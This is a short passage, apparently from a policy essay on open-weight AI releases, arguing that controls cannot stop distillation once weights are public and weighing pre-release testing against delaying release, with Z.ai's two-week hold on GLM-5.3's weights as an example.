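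Once a teacher model's weights are public, all three packages do almost nothing to stop others from training students on it. The student's developer needs no account, so there is nobody to screen or sanction, and fine-tuning the student stays within the computing limit. The teacher's developer can do more before release by testing the model against the best one already available, giving defenders early access, and withholding the weights if the tests show that the model adds a dangerous skill.

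Developers can't recall weights once they release them, which is a reason to wait when the tests are unclear. But waiting gains time only until someone else publishes an equally good model. If a developer holds its weights for three months and a competitor releases a similar model after one, waiting gains only one month, while honest users go without the better model for all three. The case for waiting is strongest when a developer's model is well ahead of every other open model. Z.ai was probably in that position when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.
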